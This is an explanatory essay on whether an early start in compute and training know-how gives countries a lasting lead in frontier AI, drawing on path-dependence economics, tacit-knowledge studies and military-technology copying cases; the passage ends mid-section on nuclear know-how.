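# The technology-tree argument about frontier AI: what an early start in compute and training know-how buys a country

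## The claim and the background it needs

Frontier models are the most capable AI systems at a given time. In late 2026 only a handful of companies can build one, and most countries have no such company. The technology-tree argument is one explanation of why that group stays small and why its early members may keep their lead. The name comes from strategy games in which a player can acquire a technology only after acquiring its prerequisites. On this view, each generation of frontier models depends on chips, data centres, experiments and skills from earlier years, so a country that starts late must work through steps the leaders finished long ago, while the leaders keep advancing. No single author appears to have stated the whole argument. Its parts come from think-tank studies, essays and interviews by people who disagree about much else.

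### How a frontier model comes about

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI models. They count it in arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) or, more loosely, in chips. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do huge numbers of multiplications at the same time. A few suppliers dominate the trade. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, names ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print chip patterns; TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the chips; and Nvidia, the American company that designs them.

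A data centre turns chips into usable compute by giving them electricity, cooling and fast connections to one another. It depends on the chip stage above all for delivery, because computing equipment makes up about 80 percent of the capital cost. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, for example, received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and by December was running an estimated 100,000 of them on more than 200 megawatts.

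Researchers then run experiments, training many small models to find out which network designs, data mixtures and training settings work better, and whether improvements at small scale survive at a larger one. They need a lot of spare data-centre time for this. AI companies spend most of their compute budget on experiments, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research group Epoch AI. They spend less on the final training run, which is the part outsiders tend to hear about.

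Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training the model itself. The model receives enormous amounts of text and other data and predicts, piece by piece, what comes next. After each batch of predictions, the training software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, to make the right continuation more probable. The weights determine how the model behaves, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. Researchers need a recipe they already trust from the experimental stage before they start pretraining, because a full-sized run can take months and costs too much to repeat on a hunch.

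The developer then trains the model with reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or repairing a computer program, and a checker scores the attempts. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers call a set of tasks and its scoring an environment, and building good environments takes specialized skill. RL needs a pretrained model that already succeeds some of the time, because otherwise there are no successful attempts to reinforce. OpenAI used RL to produce o1, the first of the "reasoning models" that work through a problem at length before answering, and several other companies released their own within months.

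Deployment means running the finished model for its users. It requires the trained weights and, as training does, chips, because every answer uses compute. Delivering a model at scale takes far more compute than training it, Jordan Schneider, founder of the ChinaTalk newsletter, said in July 2026 on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*. That same month, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

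The last stage also feeds back into the first. Companies use customers' payments to buy the next round of chips, and their engineers build each new model with help from the latest one, which they use as a coding agent, a system that writes and runs software with little supervision. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates that most workers at a frontier developer in 2027 will be AI agents. A new entrant starts without a strong model of its own, so it has to rent agents from the companies it hopes to catch, and those companies can refuse.

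### Who can build one in late 2026

Once a developer has trained a model, it has to decide whether to release the weights. Most leading American companies keep them private and sell access through an app or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Models whose weights anyone can download, run and modify are called open-weight models, and the strongest of these now come from China.

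Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make up the leading group. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any publicly available proprietary model on 3 December 2026. The top open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind on that measure. The top American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was further behind. The comparison covers only released models, and the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Other Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and MiniMax. They work with much less compute than the leading group. According to Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than Zhipu and MiniMax together.

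An AI company can be American and rich and still not be among the leaders. By mid-2026 Elon Musk's xAI was renting its computing power to Anthropic, and Leicht described Meta's AI laboratory as "embattled".

The hardware is about as concentrated as the models. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the American share of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025 at around 75 percent, China's at 14 percent and the European Union's at less than 5 percent. Google alone holds roughly a quarter of the global total. These shares are based on where the machines are located, and a data centre in one country may well belong to a company from another.

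Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who has written often on this question, counts 193 countries without a frontier developer of their own (Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*). Some of them are middle powers, countries with real resources that are neither the United States nor China, and a few of these have developers a step or two below the frontier. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere are fast followers, which aim to match the frontier cheaply after a short lag rather than lead it.

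Other countries, though, mostly import their AI. In *import imperatives*, Leicht describes how they do this through foreign open-weight models, API calls and ordinary consumer subscriptions, and he considers none of these channels dependable. An API customer has little say over price or terms, and in June 2026 a US government order shut off Claude Fable 5 altogether. Chatham House, the London think tank, has warned that even countries that download and build on open models from DeepSeek or Meta may still depend on them.

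### The four premises

With the stages in view, the argument can take a more exact form.

1. Frontier AI has prerequisites, and a developer must meet them in order.
2. The know-how that a developer gains at each step is hard to pass on.
3. The physical inputs, above all chips, are scarce and slow to build.
4. Copying the leaders takes longer than the leaders take to move on.

Therefore an early start in compute and training know-how buys a lasting lead.

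The first premise rules out skipping ahead to the newest method. If the second were false, a late entrant could learn the earlier steps from papers or a few good hires, and if the third were false, it could make up lost time by spending money. According to the fourth, even an entrant that gets through these steps at a respectable pace will reach the leaders' current position only after they have moved on. Someone can accept two or three of the premises and still reject the conclusion, as several of the people discussed below do.

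The plainest source for the first premise is *The future of AI is already written* (2025), by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who write for the AI company Mechanize. They describe technology as a "dependency tree", in which nobody could invent the telescope before somebody had learned to grind lenses. Their AI example is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. They infer from Nvidia's revenues that enough compute to train a model of that level existed only from about 2020, so better ideas alone could not have produced one in 2015.

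The second premise concerns know-how, the skill of making a process work, whether or not anyone has written it down. Leicht treats it as held largely by people. He argues that a country that wanted its own frontier model would have to hire former employees of the leading companies, who know techniques those companies never published. He calls this "somewhat legal industrial espionage". He says it works at present, and that no secret lasts long among the American companies. But he expects it to become less effective as those companies isolate their teams from one another and as their internal AI systems make outside knowledge less necessary.

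Phillips-Robins and colleagues make most of the case for the third. By their estimates, a large data centre takes about 24 months from project approval to running chips in the United States, and 42 months in Germany. Chips are even scarcer. China probably made only 1 to 4 percent as many AI chips as the United States in 2025. They add that the advantage from compute compounds, because a developer that gets its machines running sooner can train better models, which bring in more customers and give its researchers better tools for building the next generation.

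Epoch AI has published the most careful treatment of copying, an essay on whether a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute could close the gap by inventing faster, by reproducing the leaders' discoveries or by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The essay's answer is "probably not", with distillation helping the most. Timing is part of the reason. Even if a follower understood every innovation in a rival's model on the day of its release, it would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the rival moved further ahead. The follower would probably also have to do its own large-scale RL.

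"Fast follower" has two meanings, which Leicht separated in an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. One kind of follower does all the work independently, more slowly but at nearly the same cost. The other kind watches the frontier, imitates what it sees and distils what it can. The fourth premise applies differently to each, since only the second kind needs the frontier to stay visible.

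Leicht's essay on AI imports comes closest to stating the whole argument. He writes that tomorrow's infrastructure race depends more on "yesterday's buildout decisions" than on today's efforts to catch up, and that the most ambitious projects outside the United States promise only to match American capacity as it stood a year earlier. He also argues against counting on a new method that needs little compute, because the search for one itself benefits from scale and any such method would need large infrastructure before it mattered strategically. With Dean Ball, he has therefore urged middle powers to compete at putting frontier AI to use in their governments and economies (Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*). He estimates that a serious attempt to build a frontier model instead would cost roughly $500 billion over four years, spread across a coalition of countries.

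The word "lasting" in the conclusion could mean that a follower stays the same few months behind for as long as the race goes on, or that the gap widens until the follower cannot compete at all. Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) reserves the term in its title for the second case, in which better technology, wider use and reinvested profits reinforce one another. He contrasts this with the more familiar pattern in economic history, where rivals invest and imitate, and early leads erode.

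### Those who expect rapid spread

The sceptics disagree with one another. Barnett and colleagues are the oddest case, because they accept the first premise, that the tree fixes what comes next, more firmly than anyone, yet draw nearly the opposite lesson from it. If the next technology is fixed, they argue, many people can find it, often at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium on opposite sides of the Atlantic. On this account, attempts to hold back a valuable technology also tend to fail. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers carried the designs abroad.

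Schneider divides the argument differently. He said on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that scientific ideas and data even out between the United States and China over time, and that a rival can copy methods or steal weights. Those points undercut most of the second premise. But he accepts the third and treats it as decisive. He argues that what matters over a decade is how much AI a country can run, and he puts the rest of the world's advantage over China in that capacity at ten or twelve to one.

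Others point to recent releases. When Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, analysts told the *South China Morning Post* that it could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks" (Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* gives an economic reason for doubt, arguing that leading developers must put everything they earn into the next training run and that the rest catch up when growth slows. Its precedent is EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, spent its revenue from the machine on staying ahead, and needed a rescue by 1980.

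The last doubt concerns the advice given to middle powers as well as the technology. In Features and Targets' *Against Comparative Advantage*, a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce recalls deciding that a publicly funded "BritGPT" would waste taxpayers' money. The writer now worries that telling middle powers not to build models may, in hindsight, sound like the World Bank's advice to South Korea just before the country succeeded in steel.

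## What a technology tree, cumulative progress and path dependence each imply

The technology-tree argument draws on three similar ideas (a technology tree, cumulative progress and path dependence) that lead to different conclusions about who stays ahead. A long chain of prerequisites does not by itself keep latecomers out, as South Korea's late success in steel shows.

Mathematically, a technology tree is a directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by arrows that never lead back to their starting point. An essay in the magazine Asterisk traces the idea to a 1980 board game, *Civilization*, and to Sid Meier's 1991 video game of the same name. The essay's author has charted more than 1,550 real technologies this way. One path runs from silk weaving to the punch cards that controlled looms, then to the machines that tabulated the 1890 American census, and then to computers. But the chart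 gives each invention a single date, usually that of the first practical version, and its author warns that it shows little of how inventions spread. For example, it leaves out the compass's passage from China to the Middle East and Europe, which is the kind of movement that matters to a late entrant.

Progress is cumulative when each advance makes use of earlier ones. Whether this favours the leader depends on who has access to those earlier advances. In 2017 Google's researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The entrepreneur Luke Drago points out in *Technocalvinism*, an essay for the Cosmos Institute, that publishing it was not Google's most profitable option. OpenAI then built its GPT models on the published design, and Google got no lasting lead from having gone first.

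Path dependence means that what a country can achieve later depends on the order and timing of its earlier choices, as well as on its present resources. One test is to compare two countries that have the same chips, money and published knowledge today, but one of which started ten years earlier. If the early starter still has better prospects, perhaps because its engineers have had more practice or its customers have built their software around its models, development is path-dependent. If their prospects are equal, the early start mattered only for the resources it produced, which a rich latecomer can buy.

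Even if two countries take the same steps in the same order, the gap between them can stay constant, shrink or grow, depending on the follower's speed. Suppose the leader takes twelve months over each step and the follower starts three years later. If the follower also needs twelve months a step, it stays three years behind. If copying cuts its time to nine months, it catches up at the twelfth step. If it needs fifteen months, it is six years behind at that step.

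### The case for a fixed order

Barnett and colleagues write that the technology tree is "discovered, not forged", and that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. They base this view on two regularities.

One of their claims is that inventions tend to follow soon after their prerequisites, often in several places at once. Besides aluminium smelting, they cite the jet engine, which Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain each first ran in the spring of 1937. On the same day in 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed for a telephone patent and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice of an almost identical design. They think GPT-4 fits the pattern because OpenAI trained it only about two years after enough compute existed.

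The other regularity is that isolated societies converge. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, the concept of zero, tax bureaucracies and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues compare this with the eyes of vertebrates and cephalopods, which independently evolved much the same camera-like design.

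Drago accepts that technologies have prerequisites but denies that these decide what people build next, since a society always has many options within reach and can neglect some of them. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never on carts. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nobody made anything comparably complex until at least the fourteenth century AD. People can also speed up a technology's development, as governments did by subsidising renewable energy before it could compete. Drago counts AI as an example of this, because OpenAI began as a non-profit whose donors expected no return.

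The chart in Asterisk includes another awkward case, the hourglass. Glassblowing, its main prerequisite, is about 2,000 years old, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, some thirteen centuries later and a few decades after the first mechanical clocks. The two-year gap before GPT-4 is one quick case, and establishing a rule would take many more.

Barnett and colleagues reply to such examples that their claim applies with full force only to technologies that bring a quick and overwhelming advantage. Governments could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do much the same job. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. Drago objects that nobody could refute a claim of this form, because any technology that people neglected will count as not decisive after the fact. This objection seems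 right about the historical examples, but it has less force for AI, because Barnett and colleagues call AI decisive in advance and events could prove them wrong.

If the technology-tree argument is right about AI, late entrants should develop the same methods once they have the chips, and attempts to keep those methods from them should fail. In the 1990s, for example, the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, but the software spread around the world within five years. With the telephone, Bell reached the patent office only hours before Gray, and his long-lasting advantage came from the patent. To turn a short lead into a long one, a frontier AI developer would likewise need something outside the technology tree, such as secrecy or control over the supply of chips.

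A country that reaches a technology first may also gain less from it than expected. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but Chinese script uses thousands of characters, which made the type laborious to produce. Movable type transformed Europe, where a printer needed only a few dozen letters.

The argument from convergence offers latecomers only limited comfort, however, because it concerns humanity as a whole over very long periods. The Aztecs had converged with the Spanish on many things by 1519, but Cortés and his local allies still took their capital two years later. If Barnett and colleagues are right, a permanent lead in AI is unlikely, but a lead of a few years could still matter a great deal.

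### How an early lead locks in

The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known example of path dependence, the typewriter keyboard, in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). He called a sequence of economic changes path-dependent if events far in the past, including accidents, can have an important influence on its outcome. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, arranged the keys in the years after 1867 so that his machine's metal type-bars would jam less often. The industry standardised on QWERTY even though, by the 1890s, better mechanisms had largely removed the need for this layout and rival machines offered more sensible ones.

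David traced this to touch typing, which its teachers developed on QWERTY machines, and to three conditions that it created:

- **Technical interrelatedness.** A keyboard is useful only to someone who has learned its layout.
- **Economies of scale.** Each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more attractive to offices, and each new machine made the layout more attractive to learners.
- **Investment that is hard to reverse.** Retraining a typist cost more than altering a machine.

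The economist Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, turned the idea into a model. Buyers arrive one at a time and choose between technology A and technology B. Half of them lean towards A and half towards B, in random order, and each technology improves as more people adopt it. Douglas Puffert, in a survey of the subject, reproduces Arthur's numbers, which come to this:

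| | Value of choosing A | Value of choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer who leans towards A | 10 + 0.1 × (earlier buyers of A) | 8 + 0.1 × (earlier buyers of B) |
| Buyer who leans towards B | 8 + 0.1 × (earlier buyers of A) | 10 + 0.1 × (earlier buyers of B) |

At first, each buyer follows their own taste. But if A happens to get more than 20 buyers ahead, its extra value outweighs the two-point preference for B, and every later buyer chooses A, so the market is locked in. Neither technology is better than the other, and an observer who knew every number in the table could not predict the winner. Even a small early lead shifts the odds considerably, since A has about a three in four chance of winning once it is ten buyers ahead.

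Arthur also showed that the worse technology can win. In a second example, A is worth 10 to its first buyer and gains 1 for every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 but gains 3. Each buyer in turn chooses A. After 90 buyers, A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if they had all chosen it instead.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that someone who foresaw this would intervene. A supplier of B could sell below cost at first and recover the money later. With Arthur's numbers, a supplier that starts at once has to cover a gap of 6 points for the first buyer and a little less for each one after, until B catches up at its twentieth sale, for a total of about 63 points. The total rises to about 140 if the supplier waits until A has 30 buyers, and to about 380 if it waits until A has 90. In this example, delay makes catching up more expensive but not impossible.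 B can repay the subsidy because it is the better technology in the end. A late entrant whose AI models are only as good as the leader's would find the money harder to recover.

Liebowitz and Margolis also disputed the keyboard story itself, finding the evidence for the rival Dvorak layout dubious and putting its real advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most. Puffert answers that people choosing among new technologies rarely have the foresight Liebowitz and Margolis assume, and that path dependence also matters when it determines who profits, even if the result is efficient. David (2005) likewise separated path dependence in general from the special case in which a market gets stuck with something inferior. The technology-tree argument needs only the general property, because it makes no difference to a late entrant whether the leaders' methods are the best possible.

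A bigger difficulty is that David and Arthur explain how a technique gets locked in, not how its owner's lead does. QWERTY won, but Remington, the company that first sold it, did not keep it to itself. Between 1895 and 1905 its main competitors added the layout to their own machines, which was cheap to do. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the working paper behind the 1989 article, Arthur (1983) assumed that both technologies were open to everyone and noted that patented methods and trade secrets fall outside the model. A frontier company's lead depends partly on such methods.

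Applying the model to countries requires assuming that the gains from experience stay with whoever had the experience, and that those gains continue. Arthur found that when the benefits of further use run out, the two technologies can share the market. When each extra user makes a technology less attractive, each ends up with about half the market, whatever happened early on. An early start can even be a disadvantage. David cites Thorstein Veblen's remark about "the penalties of taking the lead", which referred to the undersized wagons Britain inherited from its early railways.

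### Do countries move to what is nearby?

Trade data provide direct evidence that a country's past limits its future. In *The Product Space Conditions the Development of Nations*, Hidalgo, Klinger and colleagues (2007) asked whether countries tend to move into goods similar to those they already export. They treated two goods as similar if the same countries tended to export both, so they didn't have to decide in advance what makes goods similar. They counted a country as an exporter of a good if the good made up a larger share of its exports than of world exports.

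Suppose 40 countries export shirts effectively, 20 export trousers, and 16 export both. Then 80 percent of the trouser exporters also export shirts, and 40 percent of the shirt exporters also export trousers. The proximity of the two goods is the lower figure, 0.4. Otherwise, a good with very few exporters would seem close to everything those exporters sell. Hidalgo and colleagues calculated proximity for every pair among 775 goods. Machinery, metal products and chemicals formed a dense core, and most poor countries exported goods from the sparse edges.

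They then found that a country had almost no chance of becoming an effective exporter of a new good within five years if its nearest export had a proximity of 0.1 to that good. At a proximity of 0.8, the chance was about 15 percent. They also simulated countries spreading repeatedly to every good whose proximity to one of their exports was above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, South Korea spread throughout the core within four rounds, while Chile moved slowly towards it. With a threshold of 0.65, Chile could not spread to any new goods.

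This supports a modest form of the technology-tree argument, in which existing strengths make some next steps much more likely than others. But Hidalgo and colleagues held their map fixed, although the distances between goods can change, and much of the effect may not come from similarity between goods. In *Related or Unrelated Diversification*, Nomaler and Verspagen (2023) examined density, the usual measure of how much of the space around a good a country already occupies. They found that two counts, how many goods the country exports effectively and how many countries export the good, account for 93 percent of the variation in density. Similarity had a strong influence only in countries that were already diversified.

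Nearness may help a country enter a trade, but it does not guarantee that the country will stay in it. In their data, a country that was not yet an effective exporter of a given good had a 3.8 percent chance of becoming one between 2012 and 2018, while a country that already was had a 24 percent chance of ceasing to be one. The United States gained 31 such specialisations in those years and lost 97.

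In *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026) applied the method to AI. They sorted about 494,000 papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics and treated two topics as close if the same authors wrote on both. Countries again tended to gain specialisations close to the ones they already had. China already specialised in computer vision in the 2000s, while the United States began to specialise in language topics only in the 2010s.

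These results are hard to apply to frontier models. The measure compares a country's mix of papers with the world's mix, so a country with a hundred papers can count as "specialised" in a topic on which another has published thousands. In the papers up to 2021, China's specialisations were mostly in vision and older statistical methods, yet by 2026 Chinese companies had the strongest open-weight language models. One explanation is that vision and language were closely related all along, since both came to use the transformer. If so, the map was a poor guide to what China could do next. Researchers also can't simply add frontier models to the map, because measuring proximity requires comparing many producing countries, and almost all the producers of frontier models are in two.

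### Weights, a fab and the missing landlines

If a country with no AI developer of its own were given the weights of a frontier model, it could run the model at once, as far as its chips allowed, and adapt it to local needs. It would also have a capable coding agent and a pretrained model on which to try its own reinforcement learning. It would lack the record of how the model was made, including the choice of data, the training tasks and the failed experiments. To train the next generation from scratch, it would therefore have to work out most of the recipe itself, even though a technology tree would place it at the top. The weights would also lose value as the leaders released better models.

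If the country instead received a finished fab, a factory that makes computer chips, but no engineers, the gift would be worth far more money than a copy of a model's weights but would probably produce less. The copied weights run exactly as the original does, whereas a fab needs people who can keep hundreds of delicate processes in adjustment. People can have a product and completely lack the ability to make it. In Drago's example, Roman concrete buildings stood in plain sight for nearly two thousand years while nobody knew how to reproduce the material.

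Telephones seem to be the most encouraging example for latecomers of skipping a stage as users of a technology. Across much of Africa, most people got a mobile phone without ever having had a landline. They could do so because a household landline is an older way of doing the same job, and a mobile phone does not need one to work. Mobile phones do depend on other technologies, such as radio engineering and cheap chips, but companies elsewhere had already developed these, and African operators bought the equipment. Skipping landlines therefore did not make these countries manufacturers of mobile networks.

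AI developers have been able to skip several steps. A new developer does not need to rebuild old generations of models. DeepSeek, founded in 2023, never had to build the systems of 2018, although it trained several models of its own before the one that made it famous. Developers can also skip the search for a method once someone has shown that the method works, as happened in the months after OpenAI's o1. Even the leading developers leave chip manufacturing to TSMC and other suppliers.

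A developer that starts from open weights can skip pretraining. In January 2025, DeepSeek made small reasoning models by distilling its own R1 into open models from Alibaba and Meta, with no new pretraining and no separate reinforcement learning for the small models. But none of the three companies in the leading group reached that position by building on another company's weights, and a developer that takes this route has to wait for someone else to release the next set. Nobody has found a way to skip compute, which a developer needs even to run a free model.

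## Why know-how is hard to copy, and when it is not

A late entrant that cannot skip a step has to learn it from documents, from people or by trial and error. Documents take the fewest resources to learn from and are the easiest to steal.

But some know-how never gets into documents. This tacit knowledge is hard to write down, and people learn it by practice or from practitioners. Riding a bicycle is the usual example, since most adults can do it but few could explain how. The sociologist Harry Collins (2001) notes that the physical chemist Michael Polanyi first applied the idea to scientists. Collins's own study of a laser shows how much tacit knowledge can matter.

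### A laser that nobody built from papers

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got much beyond half that pressure. The equipment cost perhaps £500 to £2,000, and someone who had built the simple version before could build another in a few days. Articles about the laser soon appeared. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built or were trying to build the laser, and at the five North American laboratories that had helped the technique reach Britain.

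Nobody Collins spoke to had got a laser working from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or people who moved between laboratories. Four of the twelve transfers he traced involved a longer stay by a fellow, student or employee. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser, and both failed.

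Part of the trouble was that even the experts did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very accurately. Another laboratory tried to follow the equations and found the work impossible. Yet another British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thought the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

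The rest was ordinary secrecy. Laboratories that saw each other as rivals let visitors in and answered their questions but volunteered nothing. One of the Canadians told Collins that a published article always shows that its authors have done the work but never enables anyone else to do it. The difference between secrecy and tacit knowledge matters for AI because a leak or theft can defeat secrecy, but a follower that lacks tacit knowledge still needs practice or help from someone who has done the work.

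Collins warned that he had probably picked an unusually good example, because the field was so new that hardly anyone had learned its skills as a student. Some of his evidence is also encouraging for latecomers. One British and one French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version of the laser. By 1974 companies were selling finished lasers, so a laboratory that only wanted the beam could buy a laser instead of building it.

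### Absorptive capacity and the latecomer's advantage

Outside knowledge is useful only to an organisation that can make sense of it. The standard account comes from the management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who in 1990 used the term absorptive capacity for an organisation's existing ability to recognise, take in and apply what others know. They argued that companies acquire this ability largely as a by-product of doing their own research. If so, a company that gives up research in a field gradually loses the ability to follow the research of others. Collins similarly observed that laboratories with more relevant experience tended to need fewer visits.

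But the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that followers can develop faster because others have gone first, which he called the "advantage of backwardness". They do not pay for the original research, they avoid the leaders' dead ends, and they can spend what they save on improving the design. In 1905, for example, most of Japan's warships were British-made, but by the 1920s its dockyards could build ships as good as anyone's. A commentary in China-US Focus more cautiously treats backwardness as an opportunity that a country can fail to take.

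Andrea and Mauro Gilli think this opportunity has shrunk greatly for modern weapons. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019), they argue that imitation is worthwhile only if a follower can easily build the necessary skills and the leader's know-how spreads easily, and that growing complexity has made both less likely.

A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Any two components may turn out to be incompatible, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of components, from about 45,000 pairs with 300 components to about 45 billion with 300,000. In most pairs, the components never affect each other, but engineers have to find the pairs in which they do, and they find many of them only by building and testing.

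Small errors can also be ruinous. A stealth aircraft's shape and coatings make it hard for radar to detect, but three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil the effect. Such precision requires specialised tools as well as skilled people. Soviet spies obtained information on how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them.

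The know-how is also spread over many more people than it used to be. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, the first stealth attack aircraft, whereas the later F-35 needed more than 6,000. An engineer who defects or is kidnapped can supply only a fraction of the organisation's know-how.

### Battleships and stealth fighters

Gilli and Gilli test this on two rising powers, Imperial Germany and present-day China. They chose the pair because the usual theory predicts an easier time for China, which grew faster, faced a more open world economy and had far better access to foreign secrets.

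Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, a battleship so powerful that it made every existing one obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of serious experience in building warships. Its naval chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, had resisted more capable ships because of their cost, and the navy had ignored early intelligence about the British design. Yet Germany copied it within three to five years. By 1910–11 German companies were making turbines to match Britain's, and six inches of armour from the steelmaker Krupp stopped about as much as eight inches of a British rival's. When the fleets met at Jutland in 1916, 2.3 percent of German shots hit, compared with 2.45 percent of British ones.

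China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s. It had help, including the wreck of an F-117 that Serbia shot down in 1999 and about fifty terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters, that Chinese hackers took from Pentagon servers. The resulting aircraft, the J-20, entered service in 2017, about twelve years after the American F-22. Gilli and Gilli judged the J-20 clearly inferior, with features that made it easier to detect from the side and rear. The engines were the worst problem. China spent about $22 billion developing fighter engines between 2010 and 2015. One engine blew up in a ground test in 2015, and three years later engineers reportedly still did not know why.

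Copying also didn't save much time. The F-22 and the J-20 each took about twenty years from the start of the project to service. The saving in money is less clear. Gilli and Gilli quote an estimate of $100–120 million for each J-20 and $143 million for each F-22, and call the difference "just 14 to 20 percent". Those figures actually make the J-20 16 to 30 percent cheaper, which is a worthwhile saving, though it was also the worse aircraft.

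Two cases are too few to separate the effect of complexity from the other differences between 1906 and 2006. Germany may have started closer to the leader than China did. It was inexperienced at building warships but already excellent at steel and chemicals, while China in the 1990s could build only combat aircraft that the Soviet Union had designed decades before. Gilli and Gilli would answer that this supports their theory, because Krupp could use its general skill in steel to make good armour, and no civilian industry teaches similarly useful skills for stealth. That is a fair reply, but it means the result depends on how specialised a technology is as well as on how many parts it has.

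The article disputed the political scientist Michael Horowitz's claim that specific military technologies are not difficult to copy. Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh published a formal reply in the same journal, in *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019), where Gilli and Gilli also answered them. Mauro Gilli told Franz-Stefan Gady of *The Diplomat* that the most common objection came from political scientists, who held that a state with enough will can master a technology. He replied that some production skills take a very long time to learn, however much a government wants them. Andrea Gilli added that engineers and defence managers had largely agreed with him and Mauro.

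Another political scientist, Robert Farley, objected that China might be behind the United States in stealth but was ahead of everybody else. The brothers replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (*The Diplomat*, 2019) that second place may be worth little when a weapon has to hide from enemy sensors, because a small flaw can reveal it. They also found it remarkable how slowly stealth had spread. A Soviet physicist published the theory of reducing radar reflections in 1962, yet thirty years after the first stealth aircraft entered service, only the United States had a bomber like the B-2.

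Their point about second place doesn't apply well to most uses of AI. A model slightly worse than the best can still write software or answer a customer, and the user loses only a little. The point may apply better where models compete directly, such as when one side uses AI to attack a computer network and the other uses AI to defend it.

By 2026 the stealth case looked less one-sided. Sandboxx's *Stolen stealth fighter* notes that the J-20 had ended a 34-year American monopoly on stealth aircraft. National Security Journal's *China's J-20* says the aircraft may be less stealthy than the best Western jets but still calls China a stealth-fighter power, because it now has many of them. The article credits "borrowed ideas plus fast manufacturing".

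The remaining doubts are mostly about testing and use. Asia Times' *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (2025) accepts that Chinese engineers can build an airframe that reflects little radar, and can measure this. But it argues that they cannot know how the aircraft would fare against a real opponent, whereas American forces can practise against their own combat-proven F-117s. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) reports a US Air Force analysis which found that China attributed American success to advanced technology, when it came from using stealth as one part of a coordinated air campaign. The US Air Force is not a neutral judge of its own skill, but if these accounts are right, China would still have a lot to learn about testing and using stealth aircraft even if it copied the F-22 perfectly.

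On the whole, the record supports a weaker claim than the one Gilli and Gilli are best known for. Copying was slow and saved little money, but after about twenty years of work China had a stealth fighter in service and has since built many.

### Nuclear weapons and centrifuges

Two studies of nuclear technology seem to disagree about how lasting a barrier know-how is. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to designing the bomb. They conclude that if the designers retired without training successors, the bomb would in an important sense be uninvented, and anyone who wanted it back would have to repeat much of the original work.

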